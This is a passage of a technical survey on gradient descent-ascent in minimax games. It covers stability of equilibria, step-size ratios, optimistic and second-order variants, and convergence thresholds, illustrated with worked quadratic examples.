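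| Signs of a and b | Mixed term | The origin is | GDA is stable there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a > 0 > b | Any c | A strict local Nash equilibrium, so also strict minimax and strict maximin | For every γ |
| Both negative | c² > ab | A strict local minimax point only | If γ > a/b |
| Both positive | c² > ab | A strict local maximin point only | If γ < a/b |
| a < 0 < b | Any c | None of the three | Never |
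| Same sign | c² < ab | None of the three | Never |

Researchers have found stable points that are not local Nash equilibria in both the second and third rows. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, which has a = −1/4, b = −1 and c = 0.6. At γ = 1 the eigenvalues are −0.2 and −0.55, so GDA approaches the origin without rotating. The origin is a strict local minimax point, because b is negative and the Schur complement, −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, is positive, although Daskalakis and Panageas present it as a stable point that is not a solution.

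Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, give the conditions a > b > 0 and c² > ab, again at γ = 1. These conditions describe strict local maximin points. Mazumdar and colleagues write that such points arise solely from the gradient dynamics, which seems too strong because they are local solutions of the game in which the max-player moves first.

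### Stable but in the wrong order of play

Consider a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2, which gives

f = x² + 2xy + ½y².

Let f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + ½y², where x is the min-player's choice and y is the max-player's. When both players use the same step size η (γ = 1), the Jacobian of the update direction (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y) has eigenvalues (−1 ± i√7)/2, so the origin is stable for any η below 1/2. With η = 0.1, GDA moves about 4% closer to the origin per step on average. But the origin is not a local minimax point, because f(0, y) = ½y² makes y = 0 the max-player's worst choice against x = 0. The function φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) is also infinite for every x. The origin is a strict local maximin point, because if the max-player leads, the min-player answers x = −y, the payoff is −½y², and the max-player's best choice is y = 0.

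GDA stays there because x contracts at rate 2, y grows at rate 1, and the rotation averages the two rates, which leaves a net contraction. This outcome is misleading for a min-player who moves first. The payoff looks settled at 0 only because the max-player has not found an improvement, even though moving y in any direction would raise the payoff.

Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, found the same behaviour in a game where the max-player's payoff is bounded above for each x:

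f = 2x² + y² + 4xy + (4/3)y³ − ¼y⁴.

The function has three stationary points. Near the origin, its quadratic part is twice the game above, so GDA with equal steps is stable there. The point (−2 − √2, 2 + √2) is a strict local Nash equilibrium, and (−2 + √2, 2 − √2) is unstable. With a step size of 0.001, GDA converged to the origin from many starting points. Adding random noise to every gradient did not help GDA escape, because the origin attracts nearby iterates. Noise helps gradient descent leave a saddle point in minimisation only because saddle points are unstable under gradient descent.

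The local Nash equilibrium protects the min-player against small changes in y, but it is slightly worse for the min-player than the origin when the max-player can choose any y. At x = 0, the max-player can raise the payoff from 0 to about 39 by moving to y = 2 + √6. At the local Nash equilibrium's x, the max-player can raise it from about 7 to about 41 by moving to a distant peak near y = −1.73.

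### Minimax but unstable

Changing the signs of a and b gives a = −2, b = −1 and c = 2, or

f = −x² + 2xy − ½y².

The max-player's best answer is y = 2x, so φ(x) = x² and the origin is both a strict local minimax point and the global minimax point. But at γ = 1 the eigenvalues are (1 ± i√7)/2, and GDA spirals away from the origin for every step size. With η = 0.1, its distance from the origin grows by about 6% per step on average. According to the table, GDA is stable here only for γ > 2.

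Jin and colleagues show that no fixed γ avoids the problem for all games. For any γ, the game

−x² + (2/√γ)xy − (1/(2γ))y²

has a strict local minimax point at the origin, and J again has the eigenvalues (1 ± i√7)/2. This is the previous game with y measured in different units. If we measure y in units s times larger, the same GDA run corresponds to a step-size ratio s² times smaller. A ratio of 1 therefore has no special status, because it depends on how one happened to parametrise the two players. In a GAN, for instance, the generator's and the discriminator's weights have no common unit.

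### Stable but neither minimax nor maximin

In the third type of counterexample, the stable point is not a local solution for either order. Jin and colleagues build it by adding two games that share no variables. At γ = 1 it is

f = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁²) + (−½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²).

The first bracket is the maximin game with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2. The second has a = −1, b = −2 and c = 2, so its origin is a strict local minimax point, and it is stable because γ = 1 exceeds a/b = 1/2. GDA updates the two games independently, so the eigenvalues of J are those of the two games together. They are (−1 ± i√7)/2, each appearing twice, so the origin of the combined game is stable.

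The max-player can raise the payoff by ½y₁² by changing y₁ alone, so y = 0 is not a local maximum and the origin is not a local minimax point. The min-player can lower the payoff by ½x₂² by changing x₂ alone, so x = 0 is not a local minimum and the origin is not a local maximin point either.

When each player has a single variable, every strictly stable point is a strict local minimax point or a strict local maximin point. Suppose the origin is strictly stable, so that γb < a and ab < c². If b < 0, it is a strict local minimax point. If b ≥ 0, then a > γb ≥ 0, so it is a strict local maximin point. At most one player can have curvature of the wrong sign (negative for the minimizer, positive for the maximizer), because if a < 0 < b, the trace γb − a is positive and at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part. With two variables per player, each player can have the wrong sign in one direction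 and the right sign in the other, and the direction with the right sign can damp the opponent's direction with the wrong sign. A strictly stable point can then be neither local minimax nor local maximin.

This example shows that the limit point of fixed-ratio GDA is hard to interpret on its own. It could be a local Nash equilibrium, a solution for one order of play, or a solution for neither order. The signs of A, B and the Schur complement distinguish these cases. Mazumdar and colleagues warn that unwanted stable points could be widespread, because GDA might settle at any saddle point of f, whether or not the players' curvatures there have the right signs. But a saddle point must still pass the eigenvalue test for GDA to settle there, so this does not establish how common unwanted stable points are in practice.

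### Optimistic gradient descent-ascent

A popular variant of GDA keeps the previous gradient in memory. Optimistic GDA with equal steps makes the updates

x_new = x − 2η ∂f/∂x(now) + η ∂f/∂x(previous)

y_new = y + 2η ∂f/∂y(now) − η ∂f/∂y(previous)

Each player follows the current gradient plus its change since the last step, which amounts to a forecast of the next gradient. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that this gives three nested sets for small steps:

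local Nash equilibria ⊂ stable points of GDA ⊂ stable points of optimistic GDA.

The first inclusion needs the assumption that J has no eigenvalue with real part zero. The second holds for step sizes below 1/(2L). Both inclusions are strict for some games.

The proof of the second inclusion relates the eigenvalues of the two algorithms. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, let r = ηλ. A displacement d then follows the rule

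d_new = (1 + 2r)·d − r·d_previous.

If a solution of optimistic GDA is multiplied by μ at every step, then μ² − (1 + 2r)μ + r = 0, so each eigenvalue of J gives two multipliers. Daskalakis and Panageas show that both have absolute value at most 1 whenever GDA is stable and η < 1/(2L).

The gain appears when λ is purely imaginary, say λ = iω. GDA multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η²ω² and always moves away. For optimistic GDA with ηω < 1/2, solving the quadratic gives a larger multiplier with

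|μ|² = ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²ω²)) < 1,

so the distance shrinks. The running example −x² + 5xy − y² is of this kind. At γ = 1 it has a = γb, and the eigenvalues are ±i√21. With η = 0.01, GDA moves about 0.1% further from the origin at every step, while optimistic GDA moves about 0.1% closer.

As the step size η shrinks to zero, the only points that are stable under optimistic GDA but not under GDA are those where J has purely imaginary eigenvalues and none with a positive real part. At a fixed η, a point can also be stable if J has eigenvalues λ with positive real parts of up to roughly ½η(Im λ)². For −x² + 2xy − ½y², the real part is ½, so optimistic GDA with small steps moves away from the minimax point, as GDA does.

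The stable points that optimistic GDA gains over GDA need not be desirable either. In another example from Daskalakis and Panageas, ½x² + 4xy + ½y², the eigenvalues at the origin are ±i√15, and the origin is stable for optimistic GDA but not for GDA. The second derivative in y is 1 > 0, so the max-player is at a local minimum, and the origin is a strict local maximin point.

Daskalakis and Panageas also compared the algorithms on a two-variable polynomial with five stationary points, running them from 10,000 random starting points in the square [−5, 5]².

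| Where the run ended | GDA | Optimistic GDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| Stable for both algorithms, not a local Nash equilibrium | 19% | 29% |
| Stable for optimistic GDA only | 0% | 25.8% |
| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

In this test, optimistic GDA's larger set of stable points made it worse at finding a local Nash equilibrium, since more than a quarter of its runs went to a point that GDA avoids. In a second test, with ten variables and a local Nash equilibrium at the origin, optimistic GDA reached the origin from 87% of starting points and GDA from 79.3%. These two hand-built polynomials show that having more stable points does not mean converging to better ones, but they cannot show which algorithm is better in general.

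The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, then updates from the original point using the gradient at the trial point. Zhang and colleagues prove that this method and optimistic GDA are both more stable than GDA, that both converge locally to strict local Nash equilibria, and that larger extra steps increase stability.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Eric Mazumdar and Lillian Ratliff also showed in 2018, according to Jin and colleagues, that stable limit points of gradient play need not be Nash equilibria. Their result covers games with any number of players, each with their own cost. In this wider class, local Nash equilibria need not be stable limit points either. Mazumdar and colleagues cite the result that gradient-based learning almost surely avoids some local Nash equilibria in games that are not zero-sum.

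In a game that is not zero-sum, a strict local Nash equilibrium can be unstable when both players use gradient descent. Suppose one player chooses u to minimize ½u² − 2uv and the other chooses v to minimize ½v² − 2uv. Each cost has curvature 1 in its own player's variable, so the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium. Under gradient descent, u changes at the rate −u + 2v and v at the rate −v + 2u. Along the line u = v, both variables grow exponentially at rate 1, so the origin is unstable.

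The proof for zero-sum games does not apply to this example because the mixed blocks do not cancel. In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, so the two blocks have opposite signs. Here they have the same sign, so the players reinforce each other's moves.

### Algorithms that stop only at local Nash equilibria

Some researchers have designed algorithms that cannot settle at the unwanted stable points. C stabilises these points, so the algorithms use the curvature blocks A and B to detect or remove the effect of C.

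Adolphs and colleagues add a curvature step to GDA. The method, which they call CESP, works as follows at each update:

1. Find the smallest eigenvalue of A and its eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is negative, move x along the eigenvector in the direction that lowers f.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of B and its eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is positive, move y along the eigenvector in the direction that raises f.
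3. Add the ordinary GDA step.

Each curvature step has length equal to the absolute value of the eigenvalue divided by 2ρ, where ρ bounds how fast that player's curvature can change. If the gradient along the eigenvector is zero, the method still moves in one of the two directions along it. The curvature step and the gradient step never point in opposite directions along the eigenvector, so they cannot cancel. At a point with A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0, the curvature step is zero and CESP reduces to GDA.

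Assuming that A and B are nonsingular at local Nash equilibria, Adolphs and colleagues prove that the stationary points of CESP are exactly the local Nash equilibria, that CESP is stable at these points, and that it leaves a small neighbourhood of any other stationary point of f in one step. They do not prove that CESP converges, only that any point it converges to is a local Nash equilibrium. To avoid computing A and B in full, they find the eigenvectors by repeated multiplication, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient.

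On their quartic example, CESP reached the local Nash equilibrium from every starting point they tried. They also trained a small neural network to classify tumours from 569 samples while the max-player reweighted the samples. When the gradient had almost vanished, the smallest eigenvalue of A was positive for CESP but not for GDA. The evidence from a small GAN trained on images of handwritten digits is weaker. CESP brought the smallest eigenvalue to zero faster than the standard optimiser Adagrad and with fewer spikes, but a zero eigenvalue violates the assumption of the proofs, and second derivatives cannot then certify a local Nash equilibrium.

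Mazumdar and colleagues instead cancel the mixed block near stationary points. Let ω = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y) collect the directions that the two players move against, and let G = (A C; −Cᵀ −B) be its Jacobian, which is −J at γ = 1. Their method, local symplectic surgery, finds a vector v with Gv ≈ ω and then moves z in the direction

−½(ω + Gᵀv).

At a small displacement d from a stationary point with G invertible, ω ≈ Gd, so v ≈ d. The direction of movement is then approximately

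−½(G + Gᵀ)d = −(A 0; 0 −B)d.

The blocks C and −Cᵀ have cancelled, so x and y evolve independently near a stationary point. After a small perturbation, x returns only if A ≻ 0, and y returns only if B ≺ 0. The remaining matrix is symmetric, so the dynamics do not rotate near the point. Solving for v exactly would require inverting a large matrix, so Mazumdar and colleagues update v by gradient descent on a least-squares problem. They use larger steps for v than for z, so that v stays close to its solution as z moves.

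Their theorem assumes that f is three times continuously differentiable and that J has no eigenvalue with real part zero at any stationary point. They also assume that the extra term never exactly cancels ω except at stationary points, and they show in an appendix how to remove this assumption.

GDA has four stable points in one two-variable test game, three of them local Nash equilibria. It converged to each of the four, depending on the starting point, while the continuous-time version of local symplectic surgery converged only to the three equilibria. The discretised version can linger near the fourth point before escaping. Both methods were also used to train a small GAN on a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, starting from the same initial weights. Local symplectic surgery recovered the mixture, while GDA collapsed to part of it. This result is suggestive at best because the comparison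 used only one set of initial weights.

*Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) presents methods for finding these equilibria in unconstrained games and in games where the two players' strategies must jointly lie in a convex set.

### Whether this is the right target

Jin and colleagues object to local Nash equilibria because they ignore who moves first and may not exist, and the same objection applies to algorithms that seek them. In the running example −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is the global minimax point, but A = −2 there, so CESP pushes x away from it, and under local symplectic surgery x grows at rate 2. The game has no local Nash equilibrium, so neither method has another point to settle at. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may diverge in such games, and that divergence does not prove that no equilibrium exists, because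 the algorithm may have started too far from one.

The two methods also don't distinguish points they should leave from points they should keep in the game where the min-player moves first. They leave the origin of x² + 2xy + ½y², where the max-player is at its worst nearby choice, but they also leave the origin of −x² + 2xy − ½y², which is a local minimax point. If B ≺ 0 but A is not positive definite, telling whether a point is local minimax requires the Schur complement A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ, which neither method uses.

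Mazumdar and colleagues have a reasonable case for targeting local Nash equilibria in GANs, where they take the optimal solution to be one. If they are right, an algorithm loses nothing by converging only to local Nash equilibria. Daskalakis and Panageas leave open whether these are a good target. For adversarial training, where the attacker clearly moves second, Jin and colleagues' objection to that target seems decisive. But their objection does not justify GDA with equal steps, which can converge to a maximin point and move away from a minimax point. A min-player who moves first needs an algorithm that is stable at strict local minimax points and nowhere else. In the two-variable family, GDA's stability condition b < a/γ approaches the minimax condition b < 0 as the step-size ratio γ grows.

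## Letting the max-player move faster

The pattern in the two-variable family as γ grows holds in any number of dimensions. Jin and colleagues prove that, excluding points where B is singular, the points that stay stable as γ grows without bound are exactly the strict local minimax points.

### A fast follower

Near a stationary point with B ≺ 0, put the point at the origin and measure time so that x moves at unit speed. Then x changes at the rate −(Ax + Cy) and y at the rate γ(Cᵀx + By). The max-player's best answer to x is −B⁻¹Cᵀx, so z = y + B⁻¹Cᵀx measures how far the max-player is from it. In terms of x and z,

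rate of change of x = −Sx − Cz

rate of change of z = γBz − B⁻¹Cᵀ(Sx + Cz),

where S = A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ is the Schur complement. If γ is large, the term γBz dominates the second line and z shrinks almost to zero before x has moved much. After that, x changes at roughly the rate −Sx, which is gradient descent on ½xᵀSx, the worst-case function φ near the point. So the min-player's own curvature A no longer decides whether x returns to the point. Only S does, as the sequential game requires.

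The game −x² + 2xy − ½y² has S = 2 and b = −1. GDA spirals away from its minimax point at γ = 1 but converges to it at γ = 100, where the eigenvalues of J are −2.09 and −95.9, close to −S = −2 and γb = −100.

### The limit theorem

Fix a game f, and call a point stable at γ if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part at that ratio. There are two ways to make "stable as γ goes to infinity" precise:

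- The lower limit contains the points that are stable at every γ beyond some finite value.
- The upper limit contains the points that are stable at arbitrarily large values of γ, possibly with gaps in between.

Every point in the lower limit is also in the upper limit. Jin and colleagues' Theorem 28 states that for any twice-differentiable f,

strict local minimax points ⊂ lower limit ⊂ upper limit ⊂ strict local minimax points ∪ stationary points with singular B.

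If B is nonsingular at every stationary point of the game, all these sets are equal, and no point keeps switching between stable and unstable as γ grows.

The proof tracks the eigenvalues of J/γ, whose real parts have the same signs as those of J. Write ε = 1/γ, so that

J/γ = (−εA −εC; Cᵀ B),

and suppose that B is invertible. Let x have d₁ coordinates and y have d₂.

1. **The fast eigenvalues.** At ε = 0 the eigenvalues are those of B, together with 0 repeated d₁ times. Eigenvalues are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients vary continuously with ε, so the roots do too. For small ε, therefore, d₂ eigenvalues lie close to those of B and the other d₁ lie close to 0.
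2. **The slow eigenvalues.** Being close to 0 says nothing about the sign, so the second group needs a closer look. Put λ = εθ in the equation det(λI − J/γ) = 0 and take a factor ε out of each of the first d₁ rows. What remains is det(θI + A, C; −Cᵀ, εθI − B) = 0. At ε = 0 the left side equals det(−B)·det(θI + S), which vanishes when −θ is an eigenvalue of S. So for each eigenvalue s of S, J/γ has an eigenvalue −s/γ, up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/γ.
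3. **Minimax points become stable.** At a strict local minimax point B ≺ 0 and S ≻ 0. Both groups of eigenvalues then have negative real parts once γ is large enough, so the point is in the lower limit.
4. **Other points with invertible B do not stay stable.** Suppose a point is stable at arbitrarily large γ. The eigenvalues of B are real and nonzero, and the fast eigenvalues lie close to them, so B ≺ 0. If S had an eigenvalue s < 0, then −s/γ would be positive and would outweigh the error, which contradicts stability. If Sw = 0 for some w ≠ 0, then J sends the vector (w, −B⁻¹Cᵀw) to zero, so 0 is an eigenvalue at every γ, which again contradicts stability. Hence S ≻ 0.

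The last case needs its own argument because an error term of unknown sign could otherwise push the eigenvalue either way.

The theorem has to allow for singular B. For example, the origin is stable at every γ in x² + xy, but it is not a strict local minimax point because B = 0.

### What the theorem does not promise

For each strict local minimax point of each game, some finite ratio is enough to make GDA stable there, but no single ratio is enough for all games. In the earlier example, written here with g in place of γ as −x² + (2/√g)xy − (1/(2g))y², GDA is stable at the minimax point only when γ > 2g, and g can be arbitrarily large. If the signs of the two squared terms are reversed, the origin is a strict local maximin point, and GDA is stable there for every γ below 2g.

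If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, the largest of their thresholds can serve as a common ratio, as Fiez and Ratliff note. With infinitely many points, there may be no largest threshold. For example, one can place copies of the game above, with g = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in separate regions of the plane and join them smoothly.

### A finite threshold for each point

Fiez and Ratliff state the result for finite ratios, at a stationary point where B and S are both invertible. By their Theorem 3, there is a finite γ\* such that the point is stable at every γ > γ\* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. By their Theorem 4, if the point is stable at γ = 1 but is not a strict local minimax point, it is unstable at every γ above some finite γ₀.

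They present this as closing a gap left by Jin and colleagues, whose result they describe as holding when the ratio goes to infinity. This slightly understates the earlier theorem. A point in the lower limit is stable for every ratio above some finite value, so the existence of γ\* already follows from Theorem 28. The newer paper adds convergence rates and a way to compute γ\*.

Fiez and Ratliff also point out that the limit is older than either paper. Engineers have long studied systems in which one part reacts much faster than another, such as an electrical circuit where a small device constant ε multiplies one of the rates of change. The theory is called singular perturbation, and a 1986 book by Kokotovic and colleagues proves that the eigenvalues split into a slow and a fast group. The proof uses a change of variables like the one from y to z above. With z = y + B⁻¹Cᵀx, the equation for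 z still contains a small term in x. Replacing B⁻¹Cᵀ by a slightly different matrix, which depends on ε, removes this term completely. The system is then block triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of a slow block, which tends to −S, and a fast block, which is approximately γB.

### Computing the threshold with a guard map

The eigenvalues of J move continuously as γ changes, so a stable point can become unstable only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis, either at 0 or as part of a pair ±iω. If B and S are invertible, det(J) = γ^d₂·det(B)·det(−S) is never zero, so no eigenvalue can be 0. Stability can then be lost only through a pair ±iω, whose sum is zero.

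This suggests a test using the Kronecker sum of J with itself, a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are all the sums λᵢ + λⱼ of two eigenvalues of J. If J is stable, every sum has a negative real part, so the determinant of the larger matrix is nonzero. When a pair ±iω appears, the determinant is zero. Control theorists use the term "guard map" for a function that is nonzero on the set of stable matrices and zero on its boundary. Fiez and Ratliff use a smaller version of the matrix that lists each pair of eigenvalues once.

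For the family of matrices J, the guard map is a polynomial in γ. Up to a nonzero constant and a power of γ, it equals

det(γI − M),

where M is a matrix with d₁d₂ rows built from A, B and C. The threshold γ\* is the largest positive real eigenvalue of M, or 0 if M has none. The reasoning runs downwards from infinity. A strict local minimax point is stable at very large γ, and lowering γ cannot destabilise it until the polynomial reaches a zero. At γ\* itself a pair of eigenvalues lies on the imaginary axis, so the value is exact.

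With one variable per player, J has two eigenvalues, and the sums are 2λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂ and 2λ₂. Their product is four times the determinant of J times its trace:

4γ(c² − ab)(γb − a).

The only possible positive root is γ = a/b, and M is the number a/b. If a < 0, as at a minimax point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, the threshold is a/b. If a > 0 > b, then a/b is negative and the threshold is 0, which agrees with the earlier result that strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every ratio.

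The construction for unwanted points gives a looser bound on the ratio. It uses matrix equations whose solutions show that an eigenvalue has positive real part, but the matrices can be chosen in more than one way. Different choices give different values of γ₀, and the point may already be unstable at smaller ratios. Fiez and Ratliff do not determine the exact threshold.

### Worked thresholds

For the running example −x² + 5xy − y², a = b = −2, so the threshold is γ = 1, where the eigenvalues ±i√21 are purely imaginary. At γ = 4 the eigenvalues of J/γ are −0.75 ± 2.17i, so GDA with small steps spirals in towards the minimax point.

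Fiez and Ratliff's first example has two variables per player. Up to a positive factor, it is

(−2x₁² − 4x₁y₁ − y₁²) + (x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − 2y₂²).

The two brackets share no variables, so we can compute their thresholds separately. The first has a = −4 and b = −2, so its threshold is 2. The second has a = 2 and b = −4, so its origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium and its threshold is 0. The origin of the whole game is a strict local minimax point with threshold 2. At γ = 1 the eigenvalues of J are 1 ± i√7 and −3 ± i√3, so GDA moves away from the origin in the first bracket's variables.

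Their second example is the game that Jin and colleagues used to show that GDA can settle at a point that is neither minimax nor maximin, again up to scale:

(x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁²) + (−½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²).

The first bracket is stable for γ < 2 and the second for γ > 1/2, so the origin is stable only when γ is between 1/2 and 2. Fiez and Ratliff embed this game in a polynomial that also has two strict local Nash equilibria elsewhere. Near the origin the polynomial behaves like the quadratic game, so at γ = 1 GDA can converge to the origin although better points exist. For γ > 2 the origin is unstable, and the two equilibria remain stable.

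### A bound that needs only A and B

The matrix M is too large for most uses. With 1,000 coordinates on each side it has a million rows. A cruder bound needs only two numbers: the most negative curvature in x, written −α, and the weakest curvature in y, written μ, so that −α is the smallest eigenvalue of A and μ the smallest eigenvalue of −B. If α > 0, then

γ\* ≤ α/μ.

To see why, rescale y by √γ as in the proof that strict local Nash equilibria are stable. J becomes

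(−A −√γC; √γCᵀ γB).

Take an eigenvalue λ with a complex eigenvector (u, v) of length 1. Changing the sign of the lower row of blocks makes this matrix symmetric. For a real symmetric matrix H, the number w̄ᵀHw is real for every complex vector w, and here it equals λ(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²). If λ is not real, ‖u‖² and ‖v‖² must therefore be equal, so each is 1/2. The mixed blocks contribute nothing to the real part of λ, as before, which leaves

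Re λ = −ūᵀAu + γ v̄ᵀBv ≤ ½(α − γμ).

For γ > α/μ this is negative, so the eigenvalues cannot include a pair ±iω. Zero is never an eigenvalue either, so no eigenvalue can cross the imaginary axis while γ > α/μ. Since the point is stable at very large γ, it is stable for every γ > α/μ. The bound is exact for the two-variable family and for Fiez and Ratliff's first example, where α = 4 and μ = 2.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, state the result in terms of a condition number. Let L bound the size of A, B and C, and let κ = L/μ. Since α ≤ L, any ratio above κ is enough for every strict local minimax point with these constants. They also show that nothing smaller works in general. The game

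−(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²

belongs to the two-variable family, with a = −L and b = −μ, so its threshold is exactly κ. A ratio of order κ is therefore both necessary and sufficient for local convergence, if L and μ are all one knows about the point. When A has little negative curvature, α/μ can be much smaller. The running example has L = 5 and μ = 2, so κ = 2.5, while its threshold is 1.

### What a large ratio costs

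The threshold does not determine how fast GDA converges. Because GDA takes discrete steps, the max-player's step γη must stay below roughly 2 divided by the largest curvature in y, or y overshoots. Raising γ beyond a certain point therefore forces η down in proportion, and x takes smaller steps. This limit is absent in continuous time, where a larger γ seems harmless because the slow eigenvalues of J settle at about −s.

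For the running example, the table gives the eigenvalues of J/γ and the fastest contraction possible with a fixed η. The last column gives the approximate number of updates needed to shrink the distance to the minimax point tenfold.

| γ | Eigenvalues of J/γ | Best factor per update | Updates per tenfold reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ±4.58i | None below 1 | Never |
| 2 | −0.50 ± 3.20i | 0.988 | 191 |
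| 4 | −0.75 ± 2.17i | 0.945 | 41 |
| 10 | −0.90 ± 1.14i | 0.784 | 9 |
| 20 | −0.95 ± 0.38i | 0.375 | 2 |
| 100 | −0.112 and −1.87 | 0.886 | 19 |
| 1,000 | −0.0106 and −1.99 | 0.989 | 217 |

Just above the threshold, rotation slows convergence because GDA needs small steps to avoid spiralling outwards. At very large γ, the slow x-player holds back convergence. The best ratio here is about 23, where the two eigenvalues meet on the real axis. Beyond it, the eigenvalues are real and close to the theorem's limits of −10.5/γ and −2. Fiez and Ratliff observe that, in general, all eigenvalues become real at some finite ratio. They suggest this may be part of why momentum, which works well when there is no rotation, combines well with unequal step sizes in practice.

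Li and colleagues prove a general rate. Fix the max-player's step at 1/(4L), choose γ ≥ 2κ and start close enough to the point. The distance then shrinks by a factor of about

1 − c₀/(γκₓ)

per update, where c₀ is a constant and κₓ = L/μₓ, with μₓ the smaller of L and the smallest eigenvalue of S. They also construct a game where GDA with these steps does no better than 1 − 1/(γκₓ). In the worst case, then, the number of updates grows in proportion to γ, and the best choice is γ of order κ, which costs about κκₓ updates. That is nearly what gradient descent on φ itself would need, although GDA never computes φ. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as its local guarantee for GDA and requires γ ≥ 2κ.

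The worst case need not be typical. In the running example 2κ = 5, yet raising the ratio from 5 to 23 speeds GDA up if one also retunes η. Li and colleagues ran experiments on random quadratic games with four variables per player and κ = 100. A ratio of 2κ converged reliably. A ratio of 2κ², the size that older global guarantees suggest, was much slower because y climbed while x hardly moved for the first 1,000 or so updates, and the payoff fell only after that. A ratio far below 2κ converged faster than 2κ in one game and diverged in another.

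If the game is convex in x and concave in y, γ does not have to exceed a threshold. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, study quadratic games of this kind. They prove that in continuous time, distances decay at a rate proportional to the smaller of 1 and γ. A ratio far below 1 is therefore slow, while a ratio far above 1 gives no faster decay and requires steps of order 1/γ. They conclude that the best ratio is of order 1. The reason to use a large γ is thus negative curvature in the min-player's variables, and because it requires small steps, it is a poor default.

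When gradients are noisy, Li and colleagues' general bound on the number of gradient samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of γ, though they do not know whether the bound is tight. For quadratic games, they prove a better bound that grows with the square of γ.

### Choosing the ratio in practice

Computing γ\* requires A, B and C at the point being sought, and even the simple bound α/μ requires the curvatures there. With bounds that hold over a whole region, κ can be used instead, but for neural networks μ is usually unknown and may be zero.

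Jin and colleagues suggest reading their theorem as describing GDA with a ratio that increases very slowly and without bound. This removes the need to know the threshold, but it makes the min-player ever slower relative to its opponent. Fiez and Ratliff argue that such schedules work badly in practice because the fast player settles too early and progress stalls. They prove local convergence with noisy gradients for a fixed ratio above γ\* and a single step size that decreases over time.

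Both theorems are local. Fiez and Ratliff estimate the size of the neighbourhood from which GDA converges, but say it could be arbitrarily small. They also note that GDA can still approach a cycle even when every unwanted stationary point is unstable.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, shows how far apart the local and global answers can be. The games there satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality in y,

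½‖∂f/∂y‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)),

so wherever the y-gradient is small, the max-player is close to its best payoff. Earlier work had proved global convergence for ratios of order κ², where κ is again the smoothness constant divided by μ, but nobody knew whether such a large ratio was necessary. Ha proves that it is. For any fixed ratio below a constant times κ², and any steps that never increase, there is a game and a starting point from which the gradient of φ never becomes small. Larger ratios only slow GDA down, since the number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ. So for a fixed ratio, order κ² is the best choice if one wants a guarantee from every start.

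The counterexample is a cycle. In its basic form, the worst-case function is φ(x) = ½‖x‖², which is easy to minimise, yet x keeps circling at a distance of at least 1/2 from the minimum. The payoff is linear in x, so A = 0 and α = 0, and by the argument above the minimax point at the centre is stable at every ratio. Runs that start near this point converge to it, but runs that start near the cycle stay near the cycle. Eigenvalues at the minimax point cannot reveal the cycle, which seriously limits the threshold theorems as practical advice.

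The factor κ² comes from a change of units. Ha starts with a cycle at equal step sizes and rescales y relative to x by a factor √γ, which turns it into a cycle at ratio γ. Because A = 0, this multiplies the condition number by only about √γ. In Li and colleagues' example, where A is large, the same change multiplies the condition number by γ.

Ha's lower bound applies only to a fixed step-size ratio and non-increasing steps. It leaves open whether step sizes that go up and down would help. Modified versions of GDA already do better. With exact gradients, the number of updates a smoothed version needs grows like κ instead of κ².

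Because the threshold is unknown, the algorithm in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* tries different ratios. Each trial fixes a scale q between 0 and 1 and uses the ratio 1/q². The algorithm also pulls y towards a slowly moving copy of itself, with a strength proportional to q. It needs this pull because it covers points with singular B, where raising γ alone may never be enough. At every step, it compares the payoff at y with the payoff at a random point within distance q to check that y is a local maximum. When a trial fails, the algorithm restarts near the current position, and after repeated failures it tries new starting points across the whole space. Under the assumptions given earlier, it restarts only finitely many times, so the ratio eventually stays fixed at a value that works.

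## Points where the max-player's curvature vanishes

At large γ, the stable fixed points of GDA are exactly the strict local minimax points, but this result excludes stationary points where B is singular. At these points, the payoff is flat to second order in some direction of y. Such a point can still be a good solution, but GDA may not converge to it at any step-size ratio.

### Two games that gradient descent-ascent loses

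In the bilinear game f = xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium. The GDA updates are

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + γηx.

If we multiply the square of the first by γ and add the square of the second, the cross terms cancel:

γx_new² + y_new² = (1 + γη²)(γx² + y²).

Every update therefore moves the players onto a larger ellipse for any constant step sizes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Nemirovsky and Yudin that, even if the step sizes vary over time, GDA never converges to the equilibrium of this game unless it starts there.

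In f = −x² + 2xy, the origin is a minimax point, since the max-player can answer any x with y = x/2, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Here A = −2, B = 0 and C = 2, so

J = (2 −2; 2γ 0).

The trace is 2 at every γ because γB stays at 0. At least one eigenvalue therefore has a positive real part, and raising γ cannot make the point stable. With Jin and colleagues' scaling of the step sizes, the trace is 2/γ, which is also positive.

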